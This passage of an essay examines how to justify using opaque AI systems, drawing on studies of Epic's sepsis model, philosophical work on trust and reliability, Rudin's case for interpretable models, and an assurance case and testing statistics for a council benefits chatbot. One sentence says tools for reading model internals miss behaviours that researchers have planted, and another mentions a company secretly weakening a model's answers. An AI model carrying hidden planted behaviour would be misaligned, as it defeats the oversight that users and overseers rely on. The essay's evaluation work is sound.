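The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis. It did catch 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital would do first. It also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model, and that customers had "complete transparency" into it. But the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across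 all thresholds. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases.

Singh's explanation was that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that supports this. The model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before anyone had ordered a blood culture, so it did little better than chance when a warning would have helped most.

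This version was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, which adds up weighted factors. If customers could see all of it, they could have noticed that it used antibiotic orders as a warning sign and questioned how early its warnings would come. Hundreds of hospitals used it anyway. The Michigan researchers discovered how badly it performed by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes.

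### The second version

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model combines the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients.

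The updated sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same places. The new version was still fairly accurate, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

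The sepsis model's measured performance still depends on how researchers define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently on 198,494 visits in the Boston area and applied three established definitions. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition, and the number of visits counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

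Measured accuracy also depends on which predictions evaluators count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the general version of the sepsis model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays. When they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would experience them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, but with an eight-hour mute the AUC was 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

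Averages over both versions can mislead in the other direction. In April 2026 TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported that a review of outside studies found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that these studies mostly covered its first-generation models. That objection is fair for the new version, but Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version and 95 were using the new one.

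None of these tests shows whether the alarm saves lives. A drug company would normally have to show that patients who took its drug did better than those who didn't.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required an explanation for everything it uses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and no one is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors' judgements often rest on experience they can't put into words. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London therefore called it a "lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones.

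A well-known example seems to count against London's view. A neural network trained on pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the ratings to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger, so the researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use them for a different decision. He wanted hospitals to use an opaque system only for the specific tasks on which it had been tested, preferably in trials against current care, and to keep checking it afterwards.

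Epic's first sepsis model was fairly good at recognising sepsis that doctors were already treating, but hospitals used it as an early warning. London's conditions would have ruled out that use without anyone looking at the formula.

Defenders of interpretability (people's ability to follow how a model reaches its results) reply that accuracy on paper isn't enough to help patients. A doctor who can't tell why an alarm went off may ignore a correct warning or obey a wrong one, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could lead to better care. A trial could test this by comparing doctors who use one model with doctors who use the other. Faults too rare to show up in a trial are a harder problem for London's view, because someone reading a simple model might spot them. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* takes the middle position that explainability is one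 reason among several and doesn't automatically outweigh the others.

### Justified belief without transparency

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask when someone is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation, such as an epidemic model, if no human could check it step by step. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone can know that 17 + 25 = 42 from a pocket calculator without knowing anything about its circuits.

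Goldman doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program computes what it should, and that its results match the world.
- **Robustness:** whether models built in different ways agree.
- **Track record:** earlier successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the field, which is the weakest source on its own.

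Each source has to be reliable too. Epic had validated its first model on 405,000 patient encounters, but billing codes were a poor guide to who had sepsis, so the large sample gave little support. The model's use in hundreds of hospitals was not a good track record either, because few of them had published how it performed. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), a later chapter, applies the approach to algorithms more generally and contrasts it with attempts to justify their results by revealing their inner workings.

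The main difficulty is that a process is reliable only for certain tasks and conditions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the same model performed differently across nine hospitals. Even with the new version, the score at which the alarm caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. Durán and Formanek also admit that they can't say where the chain of checks on checks should end.

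An example they borrow from Goldman raises a second difficulty. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, it will probably make another tomorrow, provided that it "remains at one's disposal". A customer of a hosted AI service can't be sure of having the same system tomorrow, because the company may replace it overnight and keep the name.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the assumption that people have to choose between accuracy and understanding. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models too complicated for anyone to follow from models that a company keeps secret. The first Epic model was at most the second kind.

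Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check such a model by hand. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and the defendant may never find out that an error affected bail.

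Many companies offer explanations, usually from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin objects that these explanations can't be completely faithful, because if they were, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way to know.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposed ban, places the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the black box, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely qualify.

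Others doubt that equally accurate simple models are so widely available. According to HealthExec, the legal scholars and philosophers Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues also have a low opinion of after-the-fact explanations, but describe the opaque model as typically the most accurate. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. No short list of rules does what ChatGPT does in open conversation.

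Epic's redesigned sepsis model is more complicated and more accurate than the old one, but the added complexity may not explain the improvement. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and let hospitals retrain the model. A simple model with the same changes might have done nearly as well, but none of these studies tested one.

Rudin's rule is still useful to someone considering a chatbot, because it applies to the task. A benefits office may want a language model to understand residents' questions, but the rules on who can claim are already written down. Ordinary software can apply many of them step by step, and the office can then show a resident which condition they did not meet.

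### Relying on a system and trusting a company

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance, following Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Someone who trusts another person depends on that person's goodwill and can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular walks to tell the time, but if he had overslept one day, he would have inconvenienced them without betraying them.

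On this view, a hospital can rely on a sepsis alarm but can't trust it, because the alarm has no goodwill. The hospital can trust or distrust the people who sell the alarm. The difference shows in how customers react to failures. Users had reason to be annoyed when a bug in Anthropic's serving software dropped the most probable word, but they had reason to feel betrayed when the company secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers, even though the bug may have done them more harm.

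On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone is to rely on them to keep a commitment. This doesn't require goodwill, which may seem an odd thing to attribute to a company. Companies make commitments all the time, such as keeping the same weights behind a model's name. A customer can then ask which commitments a company has made, and whether anyone could tell if it broke them.

C. Thi Nguyen argues that objects can be trusted, not only people and groups. He describes one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, such as a climber's towards a rope. A climber who kept wondering about the rope could hardly climb. Many people trust chatbots in this way. They stop checking because the answers have been good, which is dangerous because an unannounced change to the system gives them no reason to start again.

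More evidence about a product should sometimes reduce trust in it. The company has an interest in reassuring people, but patients need to trust the product only as much as is warranted, which for the first Epic model would have meant trusting it less.

### What would make a hosted model more like a drug

London's comparison works because a trial of aspirin is evidence about every later aspirin tablet, since the tablets contain the same compound and regulators check how manufacturers make them. A trial of a hosted model is evidence about the version tested. If the company changes the weights, the filters or the amount of reasoning the next day, patients get a different system under the same name.

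Drug makers do change their products. A company that wants to sell a generic version of an approved drug usually doesn't have to repeat the large trials if it shows that its tablets contain the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it at about the same rate and to the same extent. This is reasonable because the amount of a known compound in the blood is a good guide to its effect. Nobody has found a similar measurement for language models. Two versions can have the same average score but make mistakes about different medicines, as GPT-4's results on the medical exam showed.

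To restore the comparison, the company would have to keep every part of the deployed system that can affect the answers unchanged during and after the trial. Dutta and colleagues met this condition during their study, because the version, training and calibration of their sepsis model stayed the same. Customers would also need proof that they were getting the tested system, which attestation could supply. The company would need new evidence before releasing any change, unless the change stayed within limits approved in advance, as in the FDA's change plans.

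Even a fixed model needs monitoring, because the people it is used on change. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a jump in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients. The same problem arises with drugs when doctors give them to people older or sicker than those in the trial.

Regulators approve a drug only for particular conditions. A trial of a general chatbot could likewise support its use only for a specific task, such as checking a list of common medicines for dangerous combinations, and could not show that the model is safe in general.

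### An assurance case for a benefits chatbot

Engineers have long used assurance cases for dangerous systems such as nuclear plants and railways. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Christopher Burr and David Leslie extended the method to ethical goals such as fairness and called it ethical assurance. A project team states a goal, breaks it into claims that someone could dispute, and attaches evidence to each. Burr and Leslie also want the people affected to take part, since engineers alone can't decide what counts as fair.

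Suppose a city council wants a chatbot to advise residents on housing and disability benefits. It rents a language model through an API, asks for a particular snapshot, and adds its own system prompt and a search tool for the official rules. Staff still decide every benefits application. The council's main claim is that this version is acceptable for general advice until the next review. An error is serious if it could make someone lose money they are entitled to or claim money they would later have to repay.

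The table marks each supporting claim as tested by the council, attested by the company, or unknown. "Attested" here means the council has only the company's word, not a signed statement from hardware. The last column shows what happens to each claim if the company updates the service without telling anyone.

| Claim | Evidence | Status | After an unannounced update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 0.1% of answers contain a serious error | Advisers checked answers to 3,000 real questions and found none | Tested | Falls until the council tests again |
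| For residents who write poor English, the rate is below 1% | 300 of those questions | Tested | Falls until the council tests again |
| The chatbot sends complicated cases to an adviser | 200 complicated cases | Tested | Falls until the council tests again |
| The weights behind the snapshot's name stay the same | The company's documentation | Attested by the company | False if the weights changed |
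| The company doesn't train on residents' messages | The contract | Attested by the company | Stands, still on the company's word |
| Filters, routing and serving software are as they were in the test | None | Unknown | False if any of these changed |
| No unusual wording triggers harmful advice | None that could settle it | Unknown | Still unknown |
| Residents can speak to an adviser within two working days | The council's own records | Tested | Stands |

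A claim about how a chatbot responds to unusual wording would stay uncertain even if the company published everything about the model, because nobody can test every wording. Tools for reading a model's internal activity also still miss behaviours that researchers have planted. Even so, the assurance case can be good enough if the possible harm is limited and other people can catch mistakes. It would not be good enough for a chatbot that stopped payments by itself, because an unforeseen mistake could leave someone without rent money before anyone noticed.

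The council also can't determine from the evidence whether 0.1% is acceptable, because that depends partly on the alternative. The chatbot may be an improvement if human advisers make serious errors in 1% of cases, but it may not be if residents would otherwise have used a reliable form on the council's website. Claimants should have a say in this, because they suffer the consequences of the errors.

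### What 3,000 correct answers show

If a chatbot makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance that it makes none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497,

or just under 5%. With any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. The council can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. The limit rises if the advisers find errors:

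| Serious errors in 3,000 tests | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

At 200,000 questions a year, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 200 serious errors. The council would need about 300,000 tests without a serious error to show that there were probably no more than two a year.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If staff wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the chatbot might handle all versions of a question the same way. The council would then have learned little more than from 30 tests, which support a limit of about 10%.

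The questions also have to be representative, so the council should draw them at random from what residents really ask. A test mostly about opening hours would provide little evidence of how well the system answers questions about disability benefits. The system can also do well overall but badly for a small group. If only 150 of the 3,000 questions came from residents with disabilities, the limit for them would be 2%. If the advisers who check the answers overlook half of the serious errors, the overall limit doubles to 0.2%.

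The result applies only to advice on these benefits from the tested version, used with the council's own prompt and search tool. A neighbouring council with different rules would need its own test, much as hospitals have to validate the sepsis alarm on their own patients.

### Keeping the case up to date

An unannounced update removes the support for the first three claims in the table, even if it doesn't make the chatbot worse. The council may go on quoting the 0.1% figure for months.

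If an adviser needs five minutes to check an answer, repeating the full test of 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. DeepSeek has put out a release about every two months, so an adviser who repeated the test for each one would have little time for other work.

The council could therefore add a claim that it would notice a serious decline quickly, and support it with smaller tests. Suppose it checks 100 fresh questions a day. If an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%, the council has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three days. If the rate rises only to 0.2%, it needs 15 days to have the same chance. The automatic checks developed by Chauvin and colleagues could detect some changes much sooner and more cheaply, but would not show whether those changes matter. If a check raised an alarm, the council could send difficult questions to human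 advisers until it had repeated enough of the test.

A contract could prevent part of the problem. The council could ask for notice before any change to the weights, filters, routing or reasoning effort, and for the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. A small council may have too little bargaining power to get these terms. Several councils buying together might do better, and could share the cost of testing the parts they have in common.

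### People who never chose the system

Hospital patients don't choose the sepsis alarm, and residents who need help with rent can't turn to another council, so the usual defence of commercial products, that dissatisfied customers can leave, doesn't apply to them. London's argument takes account of this, because he wanted testing to protect people from arbitrary power as well as inaccurate results. But testing protects people only on average, and someone who gets one of the rare wrong answers needs a way to put it right.

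People using an AI system first need to know they are dealing with a machine. For the benefits chatbot, a short notice at the start of the chat is enough, as long as it also lists what the chatbot can't do. The chatbot should also give residents a copy of the conversation with the date and the model's name. Without a copy, a resident who got bad advice in March may be unable to show in June what the council's chatbot said, particularly if the company has since changed the model.

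A resident also deserves reasons, but these needn't describe the inside of a neural network. If the chatbot tells a woman she can't claim because her savings are too high, she needs the rule, the limit and the figure it used for her savings. She or an adviser can then check whether the answer is right, however the model produced it. The chatbot's own account of how it reached the answer is less useful, because that account may be no more faithful than the explanations Rudin criticises.

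Appeals are harder to arrange for advice than for decisions. The EU's data protection law, which Rudin quotes, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The council's chatbot doesn't make decisions, so a resident it wrongly tells not to apply has no refusal to appeal. The council could solve this by accepting late applications from people the chatbot misled and paying them from the date they asked.

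The organisation that uses the chatbot should bear this cost, because it chose the system and the resident didn't. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The council could seek compensation from the AI company if a change to the system breached their contract.

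Finally, residents need a human alternative that is nearly as easy to use. If the chatbot answers at once but an adviser is available only after six weeks, people with an urgent problem have no real choice. The adviser must also be free to disagree with the chatbot and have time to look up the rules. Otherwise the adviser may type the question into the same system and repeat its wrong answer.
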